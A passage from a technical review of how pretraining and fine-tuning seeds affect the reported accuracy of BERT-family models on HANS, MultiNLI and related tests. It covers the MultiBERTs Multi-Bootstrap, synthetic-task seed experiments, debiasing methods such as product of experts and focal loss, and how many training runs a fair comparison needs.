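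F depends on the number of runs per checkpoint, so it is not itself a share of the variance. But its expected value is roughly $1+k\sigma_P^2/\sigma_F^2$, where $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance due to the pretraining seed and $\sigma_F^2$ the variance due to the fine-tuning seed. Solving for the pretraining share gives

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_F^2}\approx\frac{F-1}{F-1+k}$$

The shares below come from applying this formula to the published F values. The last column is a 95% interval, which assumes that scores are roughly normal and have the same variance within every checkpoint.

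| Test set | F | Share due to the pretraining seed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | about 1.7 | 3% | 0–40% |
| HANS | about 5 | 16% | 3–67% |
| Spelling, matched half | about 25 | 55% | 27–91% |

The intervals are wide because the 100 runs include only five checkpoints. The MultiNLI result is compatible with no pretraining effect. For HANS, F is too large to be compatible with no effect, but the best estimate is that the fine-tuning seed accounts for 84% of the variance.

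If pretraining accounts for 16% of the variance, varying both seeds makes the standard deviation only about 9% larger than varying the fine-tuning seed alone. If the share is the same for BERT-base on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset of HANS, the 12-point standard deviation there would rise to about 13 points, or to about 21 if the share is at the top of its interval. The experiment therefore supports the conjecture that varying both seeds widens the spread, but it does not show that the increase is large.

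The spelling result shows that studies using one checkpoint can miss variation between checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues found accuracy on the spelling test about as steady as on MultiNLI, but their ten runs of each model all started from the same pretrained weights. Even so, if pretraining accounts for 55% of the variance, including it would raise the standard deviation by only about half. For BERT-base, it would rise from 0.28 points to roughly 0.4, still far below the model's variation on HANS or the numerical test.

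### Twenty-five BERT-base checkpoints

Five checkpoints are too few for a reliable estimate, and pretraining more takes a lot of computation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 copies of BERT-base with different initial weights and data orders so that other researchers would not have to pretrain their own. Pretraining each copy took about four and a half days on 16 Google TPU chips. The team fine-tuned every copy five times on each of several tasks, including MultiNLI.

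They then compared pairs of runs item by item. Some pairs shared a pretrained checkpoint and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, while others differed in both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

| Items | Agreement, same checkpoint | Agreement, different checkpoints | Disagreement rises from | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| All of HANS | 92.2% | 88.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% |
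| Non-entailed half of HANS | 88.3% | 81.9% | 11.7% | 18.1% |

The 93.6% for MultiNLI is close to the 93.1% that McCoy and colleagues found among their 100 runs. This is expected, because those runs also shared a checkpoint.

Changing the checkpoint lowers agreement by 6.4 percentage points on the non-entailed half of HANS and by 3.5 on MultiNLI. In percentage points, this supports the claim by Sellam and colleagues that the checkpoint matters much more on challenge sets. The proportional effect, however, is almost the same, because disagreement grows by a factor of about 1.5 in all three rows. Roughly two thirds of the disagreement between two entirely separate copies would therefore remain if they shared a checkpoint. The non-entailed HANS items are more sensitive to both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, but there is no sign in these figures that they are especially sensitive to pretraining.

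Changes in individual answers may cancel out, so accuracy has to be compared separately. Sellam and colleagues report that accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS varies by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Fine-tuning a single checkpoint repeatedly can produce a similar range. The 100 runs from one checkpoint varied by 50 points on the non-entailed lexical-overlap items, which make up a third of this half. That variation alone would move the average by about 17 points unless the other groups offset it. The range across pretraining seeds is therefore weak evidence that pretraining adds much variation.

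The pretraining seed had a much larger effect than the fine-tuning seed on a measure of gender bias. Sellam and colleagues trained systems to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and tested them on Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between a system's preference for male or female pronouns and the real share of men and women in the occupation. Accuracy was steady at about 63%, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

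The average scores of the 25 checkpoints had a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice the 0.05 expected from random groups of five runs. To check this result, the team fine-tuned 25 systems from each of five checkpoints. Two of those checkpoints averaged 0.37 and 0.57, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.009).

One likely reason for the contrast with HANS is that these systems kept BERT's weights frozen and trained only a small network on top. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI changes every weight, so its seed can affect the result more.

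### Claims about a model and claims about a procedure

A statement such as "BERT relies on lexical overlap" may be about the particular weights that Devlin and colleagues released, which Sellam and colleagues call an artifact, or about the procedure that produced them. The procedure consists of the architecture, training text, loss function and way of drawing the initial weights. Someone who downloads the released weights needs to know about the artifact, while someone deciding whether to pretrain another model in the same way needs to know about the procedure.

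The 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues all start from the released BERT-base, so they are a large sample for a claim about fine-tuning that model but a sample of one for a claim about BERT's pretraining procedure.

The released checkpoint may be unusual. It scored higher than all 25 new copies on Quora Question Pairs and lower than all of them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Sellam and colleagues could not match it on every task with one set of training choices. With the original one million pretraining steps, their copies matched it on SQuAD but scored lower on the sentence-level tasks. With two million steps, the number used for the 25 copies, they did about as well on those tasks and scored higher on SQuAD. The 25 copies were therefore trained with a procedure close to the original but not identical, and their differences from the released checkpoint may reflect the changed procedure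 as well as the seed.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Claims about a training procedure are uncertain because the numbers of seeds and test items are both limited. Sellam and colleagues propose a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for both sources of uncertainty, while standard practice often accounts for only one.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if researchers could repeat the whole experiment. It does so by drawing new samples from the data they already have. Here the data form a table with one row per pretraining seed and one column per test item, and the quantity of interest, $\theta$, is the average accuracy over all possible seeds and items. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is the average of the table. The procedure is:

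1. Draw as many seeds as the table has rows, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw as many items as the table has columns in the same way, and use these items for every seed.
3. Average the scores for the drawn seeds and items to get one bootstrap value:

$$\hat\theta^{*}=\frac{1}{n_s n_x}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x}\ell(x_i^{*},y_i^{*},f_{S_j^{*}})$$

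4. Repeat these steps, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the values around $\hat\theta$ estimates the uncertainty of $\hat\theta$.

In the formula, $\ell$ is 1 if the model with pretraining seed $S_j^{*}$ answers item $x_i^{*}$ correctly and 0 otherwise. If a checkpoint has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages over them each time it draws that checkpoint. It does not treat the runs as separate rows, because runs from the same checkpoint are not independent examples of the pretraining procedure.

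Ordinary bootstrap theory assumes independent observations, but the scores in this table are not independent, because those in the same row share a model and those in the same column share an item. Sellam and colleagues proved that the method still gives the right distribution when there are many seeds and many items, which is more plausible with 25 seeds than with five.

### Paired and unpaired comparisons

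Suppose researchers want to know whether a training method improves accuracy on word-order items. The table below gives invented results for four pretrained checkpoints and four items. Two items come from a template that swaps subject and object, and two come from a template with a relative clause. Each cell shows the ordinary model's result before the slash and the new method's result, from the same checkpoint, after it.

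| Pretraining seed | Swap 1 | Swap 2 | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0% / 50% |
| B | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 50% / 100% |
| C | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50% / 50% |
| D | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 100% / 100% |

The method raises average accuracy from 50% to 75%. One bootstrap draw might contain seeds A, A, C and D and the items Swap 1, Swap 2, Swap 2 and Clause 2. On this draw, the ordinary models average 43.75% and the new method averages 81.25%, an improvement of 37.5 points.

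This comparison is paired because both averages use the same seeds. It suits any method that researchers can apply to an existing checkpoint. If the two sets of models come from separate pretraining runs, for instance because their architectures differ, the comparison is unpaired. The procedure then draws seeds separately for each set but still uses the same items for both. If the separate draw for the new method were B, C, C and D, its average would be 87.5% and the improvement 43.75 points.

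When the two models from one checkpoint tend to be good or bad together, pairing them removes that shared variation from the estimated improvement. In the toy table, if we draw only seeds and keep all four items, the standard deviation of the improvement is 12.5 points with pairing and 21.7 without.

To test the hypothesis that a method brings no improvement, researchers count how often the bootstrap improvement is negative. That fraction is the *p*-value.

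Sellam and colleagues used both versions in their study of gender bias. They trained each of the 25 checkpoints further on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. Bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. The ranges overlapped considerably, but most checkpoints improved. The paired analysis gave an average reduction of 0.162 with a *p*-value of 0.001.

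They also pretrained 25 new models on the altered text from the start. These had an average bias score of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that had received only the additional training. The new models had no counterparts among the old ones, so this comparison was unpaired:

| What the bootstrap draws | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

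Pretraining on the altered text appears to have a clear benefit if the analysis accounts only for the seeds, but the evidence is weak if it also accounts for the choice of occupations.

If only one pretrained copy of the comparison model exists, as with the released BERT, its pretraining seeds cannot be resampled. Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the procedure that has many seeds and reporting where the single model's score falls relative to it. This does not show how much scores would vary if the single model's pretraining were repeated.

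### Resampling HANS by template

Each HANS template supplies 1,000 similar items, so a bootstrap that resamples individual items understates the uncertainty about accuracy on other constructions.

In the toy table, the new method helps on both swap items and on neither clause item. With the seeds fixed, the improvement has a standard deviation of 12.5 points if we sample items individually. This rises to 17.7 points if we sample whole templates, each with both of its items, because the items cover only two constructions.

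The effect is much larger on HANS, where average accuracy over the 100 runs ranged from 1% to 45% across the five non-entailed lexical-overlap subcases. The 5,000 items contribute at most 0.6 points to the standard error of the 28% average if a bootstrap draws them one at a time, but about 7 points if it draws the five subcases as blocks. For a claim about how BERT handles reordered words in general, the choice of constructions therefore creates more uncertainty than the seeds, which contribute 1.2 points with 100 runs.

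Sellam and colleagues set a precedent in their gender-bias analysis. They computed a bias score for each of the 60 occupations in Winogender, then resampled the occupations rather than the 720 sentences.

Five templates are very few for a bootstrap, however, and they were chosen deliberately, not drawn at random from English grammar. The resulting interval therefore only roughly indicates the uncertainty in generalizing to other constructions. Researchers making claims only about these five can keep all of them in every draw and resample the items within each.

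### 278 pretraining seeds on a synthetic task

Nobody has pretrained enough copies of BERT to measure rare outcomes. Yang and Park were able to pretrain enough copies of their models, using 278 seeds, because the models were small. They were six-layer networks that learned geometric facts about 5,175 cities, typically the distance between two of them. The models were given each city only as an identification number, without coordinates, so they had to infer its position from these facts.

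They fine-tuned every copy to compute the angle between two line segments, each joining two cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from the two groups. An answer within 10 degrees of the truth counts as correct. Chance accuracy is 6%, and always answering with the most common angle gets 10%.

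The final pretraining losses were within a 5% band, but out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park treat anything up to 20.5% as no real generalization, because models that had never seen the two regions together in pretraining reached up to 20%. By that standard, 216 of the 278 copies failed. Most of them still did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, where the median accuracy over all copies was 89%. Each score is the highest its run reached during fine-tuning, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

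Small differences in loss do not explain the spread. Yang and Park took 266 of the seeds and fine-tuned each from the point in pretraining where its loss first reached a common value. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%, and it correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy each seed reached after full pretraining.

To compare the two kinds of seed, they fine-tuned seven of the checkpoints 14 times each:

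| Group, by original score | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super (40% or more) | 34% | 39% | 45% |
| Good (30–40%) | 32% | 34% | 36% |
| Boundary (20.5–30%) | 17% | 23% | 35% |
| Boundary | 14% | 23% | 31% |
| Boundary | 9% | 13% | 31% |
| Bad (up to 20.5%) | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| Bad | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The pretraining seed accounts for 89.9% of the variance in this grid. That figure overstates its importance, because Yang and Park picked the seven checkpoints to cover the whole range from bad to super. When they drew 43 checkpoints at random and fine-tuned each ten times, the share was 73.6%, which is the better estimate for an ordinary checkpoint. Both shares are several times the 16% estimated for HANS.

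The effect of the fine-tuning seed also varies by checkpoint, which these percentages don't show. No seed brought a bad checkpoint above 10% or a good or super one below 31%. Only the boundary checkpoints crossed the 20.5% line, and one of them ranged from near chance to the level of a good checkpoint. The interval calculated above for HANS assumed equal variation within every checkpoint, and these results show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

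Neither favorable initial weights nor a favorable data order alone explained a good checkpoint's success. Yang and Park pretrained a model for every combination of ten seeds' initial weights and data orders. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02).

### Transferring a checkpoint's internal map

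Yang and Park suspected that the copies differed in the internal map of the cities that each had formed during pretraining. In a control experiment, they gave the model the true coordinates during both pretraining and fine-tuning, and average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. When they gave each city another city's coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 17%, so the benefit came from the correct geometry and not just from an extra label for each city.

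Their main experiments moved a map from a successful checkpoint, the teacher, into an unsuccessful one, the recipient. The recipient first continued its ordinary pretraining with an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2$$

Here $h_5$ is the output of the fifth of the six layers. The term is small when the two models represent the same text *x* in the same way. The recipient was then fine-tuned with the term still in place.

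Two recipients reached 28% and 27% with this procedure, compared with about 10% and 8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both stages of the procedure contributed. When the transfer was followed by ordinary fine-tuning, one recipient reached 20% and then fell back to 13%, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning damaged the new map.

Copying the teacher's outputs had no such effect, although it did make the recipients predict the teacher's next token more often. The models already agreed on 81% of tokens. Two checkpoints can therefore behave alike on the pretraining text and still respond very differently to fine-tuning.

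Across 274 teachers and one recipient, the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's. For this comparison, Yang and Park measured the teachers' accuracy using a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to the internal map. The transfer also worked on a model whose training data never included the Americas and the rest of the world in the same statement, raising its accuracy from 8% to 32%. Later training on statements that connected the regions had not helped such models.

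These interventions are stronger causal evidence than the correlations between weight space and HANS accuracy. They were only partly successful, since 28% is far below the 90% that the true coordinates made possible. Yang and Park also did not find which property of a map makes it useful.

### Pretraining seeds in newer language models

To test the transfer on ordinary language models, Yang and Park used Pythia, a family of generative models with ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The training text includes where each person lives and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, it also includes a question and answer about which country they live in. The test consists of the same question about the other 160, so the model must combine two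 facts it learned separately.

Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the ten larger ones, with one fine-tuning run each. Transferring a strong model's representation gave these results, averaged over four fine-tuning seeds:

| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Held to its own representation | Given a teacher's representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 10 of 12 | 22% | 26% | 40% |
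| 410M, first recipient, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 28% | 34–42% | 47–56% |
| 410M, second recipient, layers 20 and 22 | 37% | 31–37% | 48–55% |

The control in the middle column shows that some of the first 410M recipient's improvement comes from limiting how far fine-tuning can change the model, and the teacher's representation adds a further gain. Yang and Park chose deep layers and light weighting after a trial at shallower layers failed, so the choice of settings was partly exploratory.

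One of the two 410M teachers scored 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, as low as the worst model in the group. Yang and Park chose it because it did well when they restricted changes to its representation. An ordinary fine-tuning score can therefore underestimate what a checkpoint has learned.

Failed pretraining runs may widen the range among the larger models. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the Pythia runs as broadly stable with a few outliers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) identifies the 410-million-weight run with seed 3 as a substantial training failure, and that run is one of the ten that Yang and Park fine-tuned. Such a failure differs from underspecification, in which the competing models all perform equally well on ordinary data.

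In other recent pretraining experiments, overall measures vary less between runs than more specific ones do. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only 0.008 across five runs. The standard deviation was nearly the same when only the initial weights or only the data order varied, and Jordan had found much the same for image classifiers.

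Benchmark accuracy can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences among 1.3-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens each with eight different seeds. Substantial differences remained even when all the models saw the data in the same order. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of a text, was one of the few stable benchmarks.

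BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, gives a closer parallel to HANS. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether language models benefit from training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. With three seeds, the average gain on a group of standard tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher with one seed could have concluded that the method slightly harms grammatical knowledge or that it improves it, depending on the seed.

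### BERT-base as a possible borderline checkpoint

Fine-tuning seeds may matter so much on HANS because the released BERT-base resembles Yang and Park's boundary checkpoints. This is an inference from their results, since they did not test BERT or any NLI task. On this view, BERT-base learned enough grammar in pretraining for fine-tuning to find the better rule, but not enough to make that likely. How much of that grammar a run uses then depends on the seed.

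Several earlier findings fit this account. Min and colleagues brought BERT to 100% on subject-object swaps by adding only a few hundred training pairs, so BERT was already close to having the knowledge it needed. The same checkpoint failed on passives in every run, as a bad checkpoint would. A checkpoint would then be borderline for particular constructions rather than in general. RoBERTa, which had much more pretraining, scored higher on HANS and varied less in the experiments of Tu and colleagues, as a good checkpoint would, although the ten-seed study did not find it steadier.

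Another explanation is the difference in fine-tuning data. Yang and Park's examples never mixed the two regions, so no training order could teach a model how to relate them. MultiNLI, by contrast, contains a few pairs that contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic, and their effect may depend on when they appear in training. If so, the fine-tuning seed would affect HANS accuracy even if BERT-base were an ordinary checkpoint.

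The 25 MultiBERTs checkpoints could help decide between these explanations. If BERT-base is borderline, some of the other copies should be reliably better or worse on the lexical-overlap items, with little variation between their fine-tuning runs. If the rare pairs in MultiNLI cause the variation, most copies should vary about as much as the released one. Five runs per copy give only a rough estimate of that variation, so the test would need much more fine-tuning but no new pretraining.

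## Bias-reduction methods judged by HANS scores

HANS soon became a standard test for training methods meant to make models rely less on shortcuts. Researchers fine-tune BERT on MultiNLI with and without a new method and present the rise in HANS accuracy as evidence that it works. But two runs of the same method can differ by tens of points on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, so a large rise there may come from the seed.

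### How the methods work

Most of these methods begin with a bias-only model, a weak classifier that sees only the features a shortcut would use. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave theirs five features. One records whether every word in the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and another records whether the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken string. These features correspond to two of the three HANS heuristics, so the researchers already knew which shortcuts the test would target.

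In product-of-experts training, the main model learns as half of a team. For each label *k*, the program multiplies the main model's probability *p* by the bias-only model's probability *b* and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}$$

The loss is computed from the combined prediction of the main and bias-only models, but only the main model's weights are updated. Suppose a pair has complete word overlap, and the bias-only model gives "entailment" 80% and the other labels 10% each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined probabilities are also 80%, 10% and 10%. The update raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 minus the combined probability of that label. This factor is 0.2 if the correct label is "entailment" and 0.9 if it is "neutral". Without the bias-only model, it would be 0.67 in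 both cases. The main model therefore learns little from pairs that the bias-only model gets right and more from those it gets wrong. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model.

Reweighting, a simpler method, multiplies each example's loss by 1 minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, so the same two pairs get weights of 0.2 and 0.9. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) raised this weight to a power, normally 2, and called the result debiased focal loss. With a power of 2, the weights become 0.04 and 0.81.

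Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) objected in *Mind the Trade-off* that down-weighting examples wastes what a model could learn from them. Their method, confidence regularization, first uses an ordinary BERT model to assign label probabilities to the training examples. It then flattens these probabilities where the bias-only model does well and trains a second BERT on the result. In the example above, a 98% probability of "entailment" would drop to about 56%.

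### Early gains on HANS

All three teams used BERT-base and MultiNLI. The scores are for the whole of HANS.

| Study | Method | Standard training | With the method | Gain | Runs | Tuned on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Reweighting | 62.4% | 69.2% | 6.8 | 8 | No |
| | Product of experts | 62.4% | 67.9% | 5.5 | 8 | No |
| | Learned-Mixin | 62.4% | 64.0% | 1.6 | 8 | No |
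| | Learned-Mixin +H | 62.4% | 66.2% | 3.8 | 8 | Yes |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 61.9 ± 1.9% | 66.3 ± 0.6% | 4.4 | 4 | No |
| | Debiased focal loss | 61.9 ± 1.9% | 69.3 ± 0.2% | 7.4 | 4 | No |
| | The same, tuned | 61.9 ± 1.9% | 72.0 ± 1.4% | 10.1 | 4 | Yes |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | 61.1 ± 1.1% | 69.2 ± 2.6% | 8.1 | Several | No |
| | Confidence regularization | 61.1 ± 1.1% | 69.1 ± 1.2% | 8.0 | Several | No |

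Learned-Mixin is a product of experts in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example. The +H version adds a penalty that keeps this weight from falling to zero.

These teams averaged their results over several runs, which is more careful than comparing single runs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used four runs because of the variability that McCoy and colleagues had found. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs and suspected that their ensembles made it worse, but they published only averages.

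With four runs per method, the 95% interval for the gain is about 4 to 10 points for debiased focal loss and about 1.5 to 7 points for product of experts. The overall gains are therefore probably real, but their size is uncertain. The gain from product of experts also varied across the three studies, at 4.4, 5.5 and 8.1 points.

HANS has no development set, so teams that need to tune a method often tune it on HANS itself. Choosing the best of five strengths for debiased focal loss this way raised its gain from 7.4 to 10.1 points. Both teams that tuned on HANS disclosed it, and Clark and colleagues called it an important caveat. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) later cited earlier work as its reason for selecting models on HANS.

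The size of a gain also depends on which baseline is used. Clark and colleagues obtained 69.2% by reweighting, 6.8 points above their own baseline. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues list the same score as a gain of 7.3 points over their baseline, and *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* lists it as a gain of 4.4 points.

### Steady totals, unsteady parts

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also published the mean and standard deviation for each HANS group:

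| Group | Standard training | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 96.4 ± 0.8% | 92.2 ± 0.9% | 84.8 ± 5.0% |
| Subsequence, entailed | 99.7 ± 0.1% | 98.6 ± 0.5% | 94.3 ± 4.9% |
| Constituent, entailed | 99.0 ± 0.6% | 97.2 ± 1.9% | 90.9 ± 4.3% |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 48.9 ± 5.7% | 59.2 ± 8.0% | 71.1 ± 3.1% |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 7.2 ± 0.7% | 14.6 ± 3.0% | 24.3 ± 4.4% |
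| Constituent, non-entailed | 20.1 ± 5.8% | 36.1 ± 5.1% | 50.2 ± 9.2% |
| All of HANS | 61.9 ± 1.9% | 66.3 ± 0.6% | 69.3 ± 0.2% |

Debiased focal loss made BERT's total accuracy almost perfectly stable across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points (last row), but the standard deviation rose in five of the six groups. If the groups had varied independently, the total would have had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The runs evidently differed in how often they predicted "entailment", so those that did better on the non-entailed items did worse on the entailed ones.

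A shift toward predicting non-entailment can look like progress. In Clark and colleagues' eight-run averages, reweighting raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap items from 49% to 77% but lowered it on the entailed ones from 96% to 68%, so the average of the two stayed at 72.7%. With product of experts, that average fell to 67.5%. Both methods' overall gains on HANS came entirely from the other two heuristics. Learned-Mixin +H, which ranked only third on HANS as a whole, raised the lexical-overlap average to 78.5%, but it was tuned on the test set.

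### A 45-point gain over three seeds

*UNMASK* automates the search for shortcuts. A language model writes short programs that detect surface patterns, such as whether more than half the words overlap. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label, and edits to the text show which of these a trained model relies on. Three of the ten patterns selected for MultiNLI concern word overlap. The researchers then used the patterns as input to a bias-only model for product-of-experts training.

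They trained BERT-base with three seeds. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, standard training averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, and product of experts averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 18.9. The gain is 44.8 points. Welch's method, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives the 95% interval

$$44.8\pm t\sqrt{\frac{9.8^2}{3}+\frac{18.9^2}{3}}=44.8\pm 3.18\times 12.3$$

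or roughly 6 to 84 points. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the familiar 1.96 because three runs give such a poor estimate of each standard deviation.

It is more certain that the method helped than how much it helped. Its three runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. *UNMASK* does not list the three baseline scores, but given their mean and standard deviation, none can exceed 20.8%, so every run with the method beat every baseline run. Even if the method had no effect, one group would score entirely above the other in 2 of the 20 possible ways of dividing six runs into two groups of three. An exact two-sided test therefore cannot give a *p*-value below 0.10 with three runs per method, though it can give one as low as 0.03 with four.

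The gain also depends on an unusually low baseline. Ordinary BERT-base averaged 49% on the same subset in the studies by Clark and colleagues and by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and 28% over the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues. With a standard deviation of 12 points across seeds, an average of eight runs should fall within about 8 points of the true mean, so seeds alone cannot explain these differences, and the training recipe probably matters. *UNMASK* used five passes with batches of 1,024 pairs, or about 1,900 updates, compared with 36,800 in the standard recipe. It also lists a warm-up of 2,000 steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value. If each step is one update, training ended before the warm-up was complete. Tu and colleagues found that longer training alone raises HANS accuracy, so the same method might gain much less over a fully trained baseline.

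Unlike some of the earlier gains, this one did not come mainly from answering "entailment" less often. *UNMASK* reports accuracy above 97% on the entailed items for nearly every method. Its published totals imply that this accuracy fell from 99% to about 95% for product of experts on BERT, but average accuracy on the non-entailed half rose from 5% to 33%.

### A 14-point lead from one seed

To show that its pattern search is worth the trouble, *UNMASK* compares it with three simpler searches, using product of experts with BERT each time:

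| Source of the bias features | Non-entailed lexical-overlap subset |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 9.5 ± 9.8% |
| Ten single words most associated with a label | 40.1 ± 6.3% |
| The same kind of words after statistical tests | 39.6 ± 7.7% |
| Patterns from a language model, untested | 39.9 ± 8.3% |
| Full *UNMASK* search | 54.3 ± 18.9% |

The full search leads the best alternative by 14.2 points. But according to the caption, the researchers ran the three alternatives with only seed 42 because of limited computing power. A single run has no standard deviation across seeds, so either the caption is wrong or the ± values in those rows measure something else. The caption cites an appendix for the scores of individual seeds, but that appendix gives only means and standard deviations, and none for the alternatives.

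The lead is weak evidence whether each alternative had three runs or one. With three runs each, the 95% interval for the lead would extend from about −28 to 56 points. With one each, it would extend from −13 to 41, even assuming a known seed standard deviation of 12 points. One of the three *UNMASK* runs scored 37.4%, below all three alternatives. According to the caption, the subset is strongly seed-sensitive and the comparison is only a single-seed reference point.

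More surprisingly, a list of single words coincided with a rise of about 30 points on a test of overlap between two sentences, which such a list cannot express. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues saw no such rise when they trained against clues in the hypothesis alone. Their overall HANS accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 61.9% for standard training. The 30 points may come from a lucky seed, the low baseline or some general effect of the changed loss. Running more seeds for each alternative would show whether the effect is real.

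### Higher and steadier scores with RoBERTa

*UNMASK* repeated the main experiment with RoBERTa-base, again with three seeds:

| Model and training | Non-entailed lexical-overlap subset | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 9.5 ± 9.8% | 52.4 ± 1.7% |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9% | 63.8 ± 4.1% |
| RoBERTa, standard | 80.5 ± 5.5% | 74.5 ± 1.4% |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9% | 78.0 ± 1.1% |

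RoBERTa without the correction scored 26 points higher on the subset than BERT with it, so changing the pretrained model was more effective here than changing the fine-tuning loss.

The method's gain on RoBERTa is 7.9 points, with an interval from about −4 to 19, so three seeds are too few to establish it. The overall gain is 3.5 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 6.5. The smaller spread makes smaller effects measurable, but lexical overlap also has less room for improvement. RoBERTa's main remaining weakness is the non-entailed subsequence items, where accuracy rose only from 30% to 36%.

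### How many runs a comparison needs

The 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues had a standard deviation of 12 points on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset. Suppose a researcher trains one model with an old method and one with a new method, and the two methods are in fact equally good. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

$$12\sqrt{2}\approx 17\ \text{points}$$

The difference in HANS score between two runs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed exceeds 10 points about 56% of the time and 20 points about 24% of the time. So a method with no effect would appear to gain more than 10 points in 28% of such comparisons.

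The usual formula for the number of runs *n* per method is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the seed standard deviation and δ the true gain. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the comparison detects a real gain four times out of five. For a true gain of 10 points, it gives 2 × 144 × 7.84 / 100, or about 23 runs per method.

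| True gain | Chance that two single runs rank the methods wrongly | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 38% | 91 |
| 10 points | 28% | 23 |
| 20 points | 12% | 6 |
| 30 points | 4% | 3 |

A *t*-test needs about one more run per method, because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. With three runs per method, the test reaches 80% power only if the true gain is at least about 37 points.

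The formula assumes that both methods have the same standard deviation, which may not be true. With the standard deviations of 9.8 and 18.9 points that *UNMASK* measured, detecting a 10-point gain would take about 36 runs per method.

It also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. This assumption is reasonable for the 100 runs on the whole subset, where the minimum of 5% and the maximum of 55% lie about two standard deviations from the mean. It fails when scores cluster near 0% or 100%. A normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the *UNMASK* baseline would put 17% of runs below zero. For subject-object swaps in the 100 runs, where the mean is 19% and the standard deviation is 17 points, a normal distribution would put 13% of runs below zero. Scores cannot go below zero, so they must be skewed, with many low runs and a few high ones. A small sample will often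 miss the high runs and underestimate both the mean and the spread.

The average of 23 runs has a distribution much closer to normal than that of the individual scores, so the calculation is still useful at that size. With three or four skewed scores, Welch's interval is only rough. An exact permutation test is safer because it does not assume a normal distribution, but it needs at least four runs per method to reach significance at the 5% level.

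### Raising the mean and narrowing the spread

A bias-reduction method can raise average HANS accuracy without reducing the variation between fine-tuning seeds. For someone who will train only one model, that variation matters as much as the average.

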